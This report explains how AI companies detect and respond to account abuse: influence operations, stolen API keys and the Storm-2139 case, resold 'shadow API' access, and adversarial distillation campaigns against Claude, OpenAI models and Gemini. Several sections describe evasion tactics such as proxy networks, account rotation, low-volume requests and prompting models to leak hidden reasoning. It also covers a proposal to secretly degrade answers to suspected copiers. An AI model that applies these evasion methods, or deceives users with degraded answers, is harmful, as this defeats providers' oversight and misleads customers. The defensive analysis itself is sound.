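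OpenAI's investigators also compare what a model wrote with what later appears on social media. In another case in the February report, a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven posts with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57. OpenAI concluded that an account's number of followers probably affected views more than the use of AI did.

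This method depends on operators publishing what they generate, and some publish little of it. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned one cluster of accounts from Russia and another from Iran. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian group ran a front "think tank" in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see the group use its models to create campaign material. OpenAI still rated the Russian operation the most serious influence operation it had disrupted, at level 5 of 6 on its impact scale.

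OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese influence operations describes how the company assessed whether two sets of suspicious X accounts were connected. Accounts in one set posted ChatGPT-generated comments about US technology policy, while accounts in the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. Accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Every other account that had quoted it also looked fake, which made coincidence less likely, so OpenAI judged that the two sets probably belonged to one network. An X account in the campaign had also shared images used by an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI considered that insufficient to prove a connection to that operation, since anyone can copy an image.

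OpenAI's descriptions cover language, working hours, VPNs and content. They don't mention payment cards or device fingerprints, which may have mattered just as much but would be more useful for an operator to know about. As a result, outsiders can check only part of the evidence. OpenAI tied the International Burke Institute to the Russian accounts it banned in August 2026. A professor whom the institute listed as an expert later told Fortune that she had no association with it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). The institute replied that other people's use of its publications didn't prove coordination. Fortune's reporting supports the charge that the institute's website misused researchers' names, but only OpenAI can see what connects the ChatGPT accounts.

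An operation can continue after a company bans a cluster of its accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that OpenAI banned accounts that were generating material for a Russian campaign it had exposed a year earlier. The actor was also making videos with other companies' AI tools. When an operator moves between companies, each company sees only part of the activity, so published reports can help the others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits Anthropic's reporting with revealing a link between an operation Anthropic had disrupted and an actor OpenAI had banned the year before.

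### What is a flag worth?

Investigators can spend weeks on one network, but the company has only an automatic score for most accounts. Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag honest people if abusers are rare enough. This is the base-rate problem, and an example with invented rates shows how large it can be.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users and 0.1% of them are abusive. Its detector catches 99% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of other users.

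| | Abusive users | Honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.2 million | 1,198.8 million |
| Flagged | 1.19 million | 5.99 million |
| Not flagged | 12,000 | 1,192.8 million |

The detector flags about 7.2 million people, of whom 1.19 million are abusive, so only about one flag in six is correct. In general, if *p* is the share of users who are abusive, *c* the share of abusers the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest users it flags, the proportion of correct flags is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Catching the last 1% of abusers would barely change this proportion. To make half the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.1%, and a stricter threshold usually lets more abusers through.

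The errors also add up over time. If the detector ran once a month and its mistakes were independent from month to month, about 6% of honest users, or some 70 million people, would be falsely flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the detector would tend to wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as those who always use a VPN, so fewer users would be affected.

If the company banned every flagged account, it would shut out about five honest users for each abuser. Requiring flagged users to pass a second test would make bans much more accurate. Suppose 80% of the flagged abusers and 5% of the flagged honest users fail it. About 950,000 abusers and 300,000 honest people would then be banned, so roughly three out of four bans would be correct. However, nearly 240,000 flagged abusers would pass and regain access. The calculation assumes that the second test relies on different evidence.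 If both tests penalize people for using a VPN, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

Linking accounts also improves the odds, because it narrows the search to a group in which abuse is more common. Among accounts that share a card or device with a known scammer, perhaps 20% are abusive instead of 0.1%. The same detector would then be right about 98% of the time, again provided that it doesn't count the shared card a second time. A company can therefore reasonably ban accounts in a well-established cluster for behavior that would justify only a check elsewhere.

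The second test can be another CAPTCHA, a code sent to a phone, a temporary limit on use, a staff review or an identity check. Anthropic's ID checks on flagged accounts fit this approach. OpenAI's help center lists failing to complete a required identity check as one possible reason for losing an account, according to National Business Daily's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026).

Companies don't always give people this chance first. On November 7 and 8, 2026, many ChatGPT users reported suddenly losing their accounts, some without an email. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified and said they included $200-a-month subscriptions. 机器之心 found that many of the affected accounts had apparently been shared or used to resell access, but some people said they had done neither. OpenAI's support staff directed users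 to the appeals process without explaining the closures, and National Business Daily noted that the company hadn't published the total number. Without that total or a count of successful appeals, outsiders can't tell how many of the bans were mistakes.

In an earlier case, OpenAI mistakenly banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher used its models for reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works). According to 机器之心, the company restored the account 11 days later, apologized, and said that it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

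## How do companies deal with stolen, shared and resold accounts?

After Ana passes an identity check, a thief may take over her account, or she may lend or sell it. Better sign-in security helps against theft, because Ana and the company both want to shut the thief out. But if she sells the account, she will give the buyer whatever they need to sign in, so the company has to rely on other evidence, such as the number of devices and the pattern of use.

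### Stronger sign-in

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, usually something the account holder has. The most familiar is a six-digit code, which the company sends by text message or an app calculates from the current time and a secret that the phone and the company share. Either kind stops a thief who only has the password. But a fake sign-in page can collect the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds. Criminals also sometimes get texted codes by persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card.

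Passkeys protect against fake sign-in pages. When Ana creates a passkey, her device generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the company the public one. At each sign-in, the company sends a random number, Ana unlocks her device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The company checks the signature with the public key. The browser only offers the passkey at the web address where Ana created it, so a lookalike site can't use it to sign in as her, even if she thinks the site is real. Many passkeys sync between a person's devices, but the private key on a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone, never leaves that device.

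On April 30, 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional setting that allows sign-in only with passkeys or hardware keys. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) recommends it for people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists, dissidents and elected officials. Other consumer platforms had offered such people phishing-resistant sign-in for years, as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* noted. Gemini users, for example, sign in with an ordinary Google account, which supports passkeys.

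OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, as it stood in October 2026, describes a setting that covers both ChatGPT and Codex. The setting turns off passwords, sign-in codes and recovery by email or text message, since an attacker who controls someone's inbox could otherwise use it to take over the account. Users need at least two passkeys or security keys, including one that works across devices, and they also save single-use recovery keys. The account unlocks 48 hours after someone enters a recovery key, presumably to give the real owner time to react if a thief has found the keys. Support staff can't reset the password or remove the setting, so a user who loses all their passkeys, security keys and recovery keys may lose the account for good. That risk is a good reason to make the setting optional for most users. OpenAI does require it, with a hardware-backed passkey, for individual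 members of its program for vetted cybersecurity users, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Hardware keys also make accounts harder to resell. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security key* argues that compromised accounts become more expensive to create and resell if nobody can copy the credential. A seller can send a password to 50 buyers but can mail a security key to only one. However, the key only protects the sign-in, so a seller who keeps it can sign in on their own computer and pass buyers' requests through the open session. OpenAI's setting shortens sessions, which makes this more tedious but still possible.

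Businesses usually manage staff access through single sign-on. An employee who opens ChatGPT is sent to a sign-in page controlled by the employer, often through a specialist firm called an identity provider. The provider checks the employee and sends the AI company a digitally signed message confirming their identity. The employer decides what proof its staff must give, and can cut off someone who leaves by disabling a single account. The AI company depends on the employer to do this well. OpenAI doesn't offer Advanced Account Security for enterprise-managed accounts. It instead accepts a statement from organizations in its cybersecurity program that their single sign-on resists phishing.

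### Stolen API keys and Storm-2139

Single sign-on doesn't protect API keys, because software has to use them without a person there to touch a security key or type a code. Anyone who has an API key can use it, and its owner gets the bill. GPT-5's official price in late 2025 was $10 per million output tokens, so a thief who generated a billion tokens would cost the owner $10,000.

Programmers often leak keys by accident, for example by publishing code with a key still in it. Criminals also steal keys with malware. SecurityBrief, reporting on Google research, describes malware that looks for the configuration files of coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text. In one break-in, the attacker used an exposed token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to get into the victim's cloud account and switch on AI services there without needing an AI key.

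The best-known case of key theft involves Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had collected the keys from public websites.

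The group ran a business on these keys. According to Security Affairs, "creators" developed the tools, "providers" adapted and supplied them, and users generated the content, much of it involving celebrities and sexual imagery. Schneier (2025) explains in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* that the service relayed customers' requests through a proxy server. The proxy made each request look like it came from legitimate Azure software and authenticated it with a stolen key. An identity check on the account would have found a real customer who had been careless with a key but had done nothing else wrong.

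Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It obtained control of a website central to the operation. *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* (teiss) identifies the site as aitism.net. According to CISO2CISO, the seizure and the unsealed court papers led members to speculate in their chat channels about whose identities had come out, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame the others. People also shared the lawyers' photographs and personal details. On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four members, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025).

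The lawsuit disrupted the service and exposed some of the people behind it, which Microsoft couldn't have done by canceling the keys alone. But a civil suit doesn't send anyone to prison, and a court in Virginia has little power over people in Iran or Vietnam. The suit also didn't reduce the supply of exposed keys. teiss reported evidence that the group had targeted other providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Almost two years after the suit began, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described a hacktivist who had used stolen API keys in a campaign against multiple victims.

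Customers can limit the damage from a stolen key by capping their spending, replacing keys regularly and, where the provider allows it, restricting keys to their own network addresses. The provider can watch for sudden changes in how a key is used, such as ten times the usual traffic coming from a new country. A thief who uses only a little of each key's allowance would be harder to notice.

### The market for resold access

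Besides using stolen accounts, resellers can open accounts in bulk or buy subscriptions and sell shares in them. Google's threat intelligence researchers describe professional middleware and automated sign-up systems that give attackers anonymous access to premium models. The operators exploit free trials and switch to new accounts as they use up the old ones. Suppose a new account comes with $5 of free credit and costs 50 cents to create. The operator then gets model use at a tenth of the official price and can replace a banned account for another 50 cents.

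The customer sends a request to the reseller, whose software picks an account with unused allowance and forwards the request through it. If that account has stopped working, the software can try another. The AI company sees the reseller's accounts but not the customer, so it can't tell a student in an unsupported country from a hacker. Operators have used similar proxy networks for distillation.

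Rising prices suggest that demand for stolen accounts is strong. According to SecurityBrief, Google's researchers found that the average marketplace price of stolen credentials for Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro had more than doubled in 2026. Google linked the increase to the cost of premium models and computing power. Stricter checks may also have raised prices by making accounts scarcer, which would be a sign that the checks were working.

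On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked the resale of AI access to actual cyberattacks. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three NCSC officials described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The agency said the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no capability they would otherwise lack, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

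Neither Johnson nor Martin says how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models. The split matters for policy because an attacker who loses a reseller can download an open model instead. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike told a conference in November that older open models such as DeepSeek worked well enough for many of the groups his company tracks. Closing resellers would therefore mainly hinder attackers who need the strongest models.

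### Do resellers sell what they advertise?

The most detailed evidence about resellers comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity institute. The study covers "shadow APIs", which are services that sell access through their own credentials, get around official regional restrictions, and don't disclose where their access comes from. The definition excludes intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which publish their sources.

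The team began with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which called at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the same web addresses and identified 17 services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Most of these researchers worked in places such as China, where the official services restrict access. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down by the time of writing. Eleven relied on OneAPI, a free program for managing keys and routing requests, or on software derived from it.

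Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models from each of three popular services, which it labeled A, E and H. One test sends a model a fixed set of questions and measures how close the answers are to those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

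| Service | Advertised model | Closest match | Price relative to the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | The same |
| H | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1.09 times |
| A | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | More than 7 times |

Zhang and colleagues also tried the test on six endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which model each one ran. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 cases should produce about one false alarm at most, so most of the 11 failures are probably real. Not all of them look like fraud, though. In four, the answers matched a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 where the seller advertised GPT-5-mini.

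The test identified all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the right model, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had disabled or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The researchers found no relationship between price and the loss of accuracy.

These results come from three services popular with academics, and resellers that cater to criminals may behave differently. The results still suggest that a reseller's customer numbers are a poor measure of how many people have got around an AI company's controls, since some of those customers are using a different company's model. Customers also have to trust the reseller with everything they type. A company can ban the reseller's accounts when it finds them. OpenAI's November 2026 rule on prior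 approval leaves such sellers less room to argue that they comply, but a contract is hard to enforce against a seller nobody can identify.

### Outside agents on consumer subscriptions

Some customers use their own subscriptions through software the AI company didn't write. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, carries out tasks on its own using whichever model the user connects. Thousands of people had connected it to Claude Pro or Max subscriptions, paying a flat monthly price instead of the API's per-token price. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic ended this arrangement on April 4, 2026. Subscribers could still use OpenClaw with Claude if they paid separately for "extra usage", and some faced costs up to 50 times higher. Google also limited the use of OpenClaw on its consumer subscriptions in 2026.

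A flat price covers a company's costs if most subscribers use much less than their maximum, but an agent can keep sending requests all night. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) suggested that "all-you-can-eat" subscriptions might not survive this kind of use.

Restricting subscriptions to a company's own apps would also help it detect abuse, because traffic from any other program would be a useful warning sign. A subscription that sends requests around the clock through unofficial software looks a lot like one that a reseller has added to a pool. Charging by the token also removes most of the profit in reselling a flat-rate plan.

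OpenClaw's creator called Anthropic's decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He wasn't a neutral critic, since he had joined OpenAI in February, but the decision did raise costs. In May, Anthropic partly reversed it, announcing that paid plans would again support outside agents, with a separate monthly credit. According to Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude, Pro subscribers would get $20 of credit a month starting June 15, and Max subscribers would get $100 or $200 depending on their plan. Once they used up the credit, they could pay API rates or wait until the next month. Zed told its users that this was still a major cost increase for anyone who used agents heavily.

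The terms suggest that cost was Anthropic's main concern. If the company had considered OpenClaw a serious abuse risk, it probably wouldn't have let users pay for as much access as they wanted. The new credit's limit also applied to Anthropic's own Claude Code when people ran it from a script or inside another company's editor. OpenAI used the dispute to attract heavy users to Codex, according to Axios. OpenAI's own plan for a token-based allowance in December suggests that it faces the same costs.

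## How did the copying of models through fake accounts change the controls?

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, several Chinese developers have used the proxy networks that resell model access to collect huge numbers of answers from American models, then trained their own models on those answers. Copying a model this way usually takes a great many accounts, whereas a scammer may need only one, so controls that judge each account by its own behavior can easily miss the copying. Since early 2026 the companies have put more effort into checks that span many accounts and into making each answer less useful to a copier.

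### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student until it tends to give similar ones. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google named the technique in 2015. It saves a lot of work because a strong model's answers are mostly clear and correct, and the developer can choose questions that target the skills the student lacks. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write practice tasks for it.

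Distillation is ordinary when the teacher model's owner agrees to it, and AI companies routinely use it to make their smaller, cheaper models. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* counts distillation as authorized if it happens inside one company or if an open model's license permits it. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also further trained six smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1.

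Adversarial distillation is the same process without permission. The Forum's main concern is that the student may pick up the teacher's skills without its safeguards. This is plausible because the copier chooses the questions and has no reason to include any that the teacher would refuse. The student is therefore trained on thousands of examples of skilled work and hardly any refusals. The copier could add safety training later, but might not.

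People who copy a model need many accounts because they need so many examples. Suppose a subscription allows 200 messages a day. Collecting 800,000 answers would take 4,000 days, or about 11 years, with one subscription, but only four days with 1,000. A business could instead buy a much higher limit on a single API account, but then the AI company would have only one name to look up and one account to close. A Chinese lab that wants Claude can't do this, since Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access in China.

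Copiers particularly want the model's reasoning. Models such as GPT-6 Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text (the "chain of thought") contains steps that the final answer leaves out. A model trained on the full text can learn how the original model solves a problem as well as what it concludes. OpenAI shows users only a summary of the chain of thought.

### What Anthropic found in February 2026

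On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported a total of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | What tied the traffic to the developer |
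|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

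MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%.

The average is about 670 exchanges per account. If an account lasted a month, that would be 22 a day, which a programmer who uses Claude for work could easily exceed. Usage varied widely, though. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least roughly 3,400 exchanges each. A limit on volume might catch accounts like those, but it would miss many of the others unless it was low enough to stop a lot of honest customers too.

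The prompts didn't look suspicious individually either. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which an honest analyst might also write. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of such prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Companies use such links to find scam networks, but here the content of the requests mattered more, because the copiers weren't asking for anything harmful.

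Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. This shift is good evidence that someone was following Claude's best capabilities closely, although it doesn't by itself identify who.

The labs reached Claude through commercial proxy services that spread requests over Anthropic's own API and outside cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This makes detection harder because an account that carries both kinds of requests has no clear pattern. Anthropic didn't specify how many of these accounts were among the 24,000 it attributed to the three labs.

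Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attributions, and said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. But it published none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to particular labs, though they can check the arithmetic and judge whether the story makes sense.

### The other American companies' complaints

Others made similar accusations before Anthropic did. Just Security traces them to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI began an investigation with Microsoft after DeepSeek released R1.

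On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes the memo as accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, using new methods to evade detection and third-party services to hide where accounts came from. OpenAI had also observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Around the same time, Google disclosed that it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at getting Gemini to reveal its reasoning.

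Google's campaign was less than 1% of the size of MiniMax's, but the two numbers measure different things. A prompt that extracts hidden reasoning may be as useful to a copier as many ordinary answers, so copiers who target reasoning can manage with fewer requests, which makes them harder to detect by volume.

### Four requests per user

In July 2026, OpenAI disrupted a campaign to obtain the reasoning that it withholds from users. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in a readable form. OpenAI said they "did not break our encryption" or get into a database.

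*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the first low-level activity to July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users that fit the same pattern. That figure counts attempts, and not all of them succeeded. The number of suspicious users had passed 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

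At the peak, users averaged about four requests each over two days. A rate limit can't stop someone who sends four requests, and a bot test that looks for days of uninterrupted activity won't flag them. To catch such users, a company has to recognize the request itself or see that thousands of accounts are making similar ones.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give CyberScoop more information "for security reasons". OpenAI has a real reason for secrecy because the operators could use the evidence to avoid detection next time, but it still gave the public less information than Anthropic did in February. CyberScoop also asked Moonshot for comment, and its article included no reply.

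OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the flaw, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. It warned that other companies' models had the same flaw. Outside researchers had independently reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, so a determined copier could probably have found it again.

### Making an answer less useful to a copier

On November 20, 2026, OpenAI described its defenses in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The company trains its models to recognize and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning. Classifiers check the models' inputs and outputs, including the data they send to outside tools. Other systems look for coordinated groups of accounts, and OpenAI acts against a whole group at once.

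OpenAI tested the first part of this by having six AI models attack its own. The attackers saw only what an outside customer would see and could change their approach as they went. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), the results were:

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier questions | 54.0% | 0.2% |
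| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The change matters most when combined with account controls. Suppose a copier wants 10,000 pieces of reasoning from earlier questions, and each account can make four attempts before OpenAI notices it. The copier needs about 4,600 accounts if 54% of attempts succeed, and 1.25 million if 0.2% do. Even at 50 cents per account, as in the earlier example of free trials, the total cost rises from about $2,300 to $625,000.

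That calculation assumes that OpenAI's rates hold outside its own tests, and they may not. OpenAI didn't expect the method used in July, and another unexpected method could raise the rate again. Both the model and the defenses also differ in the comparison, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. OpenAI says it has started to apply some of the improved defenses to GPT-6 Astra as well.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent distillation from ordinary answers. OpenAI ran an experiment on how much difference it makes. It took the work of a teacher about as strong as Astra on programming and defensive security tasks, and trained two copies of the same student on it. One saw the full reasoning and the other only the summaries that users see. After some further training with rewards for correct answers, both took two cybersecurity tests, with up to about 520,000 tokens to think:

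| Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, on exploiting known flaws in software such as browsers | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The full reasoning clearly helped, and the result supports OpenAI's argument that records of harmless work can pass on skills with harmful uses. But the student trained only on summaries scored about three-quarters as high, though it may have had some of that ability before the training. When the students had far fewer tokens to think with, about 16,000 on ExploitBench, the one trained on summaries did better, at 18.0% against 13.6%. OpenAI tested one student model and says it will try others.

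### New rules and their costs

The measure that most directly affects who can open an account came in February, when Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because fraudsters had exploited these routes most often. Such programs commonly offer free credit, discounts or wider access, which also attracts copiers. Students and small startups tend to have fewer documents than established companies, so honest applicants among them may find the extra checks hardest to pass.

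OpenAI has relied more on finding accounts after they open. 日本時事新聞 reports that it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in coordinated groups each week, and that the number rose sharply over the summer of 2026. In a busy week, OpenAI may act on as many accounts as Anthropic found in all three campaigns together. These figures show a great deal of effort but don't measure success. The number could have risen because detection improved, copying increased, or operators replaced banned accounts more quickly. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the accounts belonged to honest users.

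OpenAI changed its usage policies on the same day as the report. They now prohibit customers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to write training data or tasks, grade answers, or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. They also forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. The rules cover people who do this for someone else and never train a model themselves, such as a data supplier whose client does the distilling.

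The controls also burden legitimate developers. With the newest models, if a developer's software edits an earlier part of a conversation, the API discards the model's reasoning from that point on. Many programs do this innocently, for example by shortening a long history to save money. The model then has to redo its reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends that developers add to the history without rewriting it, or shorten it with OpenAI's own tool.

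O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to keeping reasoning traces secret. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it when an agent works unattended, because it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. For example, it could show the owner that the agent is about to delete a database. A summary may often be enough, but the customer has to trust that it includes any warning signs.

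Anthropic took similar steps on October 12, 2026. It reported that new classifiers had cut the amount of reasoning extracted on its platforms by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while mistakenly blocking fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests. Anthropic was more open about such mistakes than OpenAI, whose November report gave no false positive rate. Anthropic also acknowledged that some developers had to change their software and that it charges for requests it blocks.

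Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, testified to the US Senate in April 2026 that the leading companies' efforts against misuse had met with "mixed success" and that the companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access (Toner, 2026).

### Sharing evidence with competitors

In February Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities, because proxy networks spread their traffic over several providers. An indicator might be a network address, a payment pattern or a distinctive prompt that recurs in fraudulent traffic. The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on distillation the same day, and OpenAI later shared information about the July campaign with the Forum. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* called the cooperation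 between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google unlikely, because the three compete fiercely for customers.

Because the companies compete, US antitrust law also limits what they can agree to do together. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and a list of addresses used by fraudsters seems similar to that kind of information. A joint decision to refuse service to a particular developer would be riskier, because it could count as a group boycott of a rival. It is safer for the companies to share the evidence and decide separately whom to ban.

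OpenAI's November report comes closer to this limit by advising other developers to align their enforcement criteria with those of their partners. This is routine when the partner is a cloud company that resells the developer's model, but if the partner is a competing lab, lawyers would probably want to review the arrangement first.

### The US agencies' warning

The US government adopted much of the companies' account during 2026. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement"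 of these companies' strategy. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

The agencies said the copiers get access through resellers known as "transfer stations", buy premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies recommended three ways for US companies to respond.

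One is better detection, for which the agencies suggest looking for subscribers who use far more than their plan normally involves, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signals are well suited to detecting shared subscriptions, but they would have missed users who sent four requests each, as in July. They can also match legitimate use, such as when a programmer subscribes the day before a deadline.

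The agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the collected data less useful. This could work, because a model trained on slightly wrong answers would learn the errors, but it is troubling when the suspect may be innocent. If a company bans Ana by mistake, she knows about it and can appeal, but if it quietly gives her worse code, she may never find out and may build a product on it. The agencies report that copiers have sophisticated methods for checking the quality of answers, so they may notice the changes before honest customers do.

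They also recommend comparing evidence across model developers, cloud platforms and services that aggregate models. The recommendation supports what the companies were already doing, but it doesn't exempt them from antitrust law.

The warning is unusually specific and lists the models that each company supposedly copied, but the lists contain problems. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The dozen include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive license, so training on its outputs would count as authorized under the Frontier Model Forum's definition. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason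 to be cautious about details that outsiders can't check.

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) calls the agencies' challenge to DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost their sharpest line. The agencies say the figure is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek got through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

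### Gemini becomes the next target

In early December 2026, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers were turning to Google's newest models because Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs harder to copy. Faisal's *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind noticed a surge of unusual demand for Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) cited two people familiar with Google DeepMind's internal discussions, who said it is banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. Google hasn't commented publicly, and the report didn't name the Chinese companies.

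If the report is right, it is the best sign so far that the new controls have some effect, because copiers wouldn't switch to another model if the old ones were still easy to use. It also shows that one company can achieve little alone. Copiers can train a model on Gemini's outputs as well as on Claude's, so stricter controls at two companies may mainly send them to the third.

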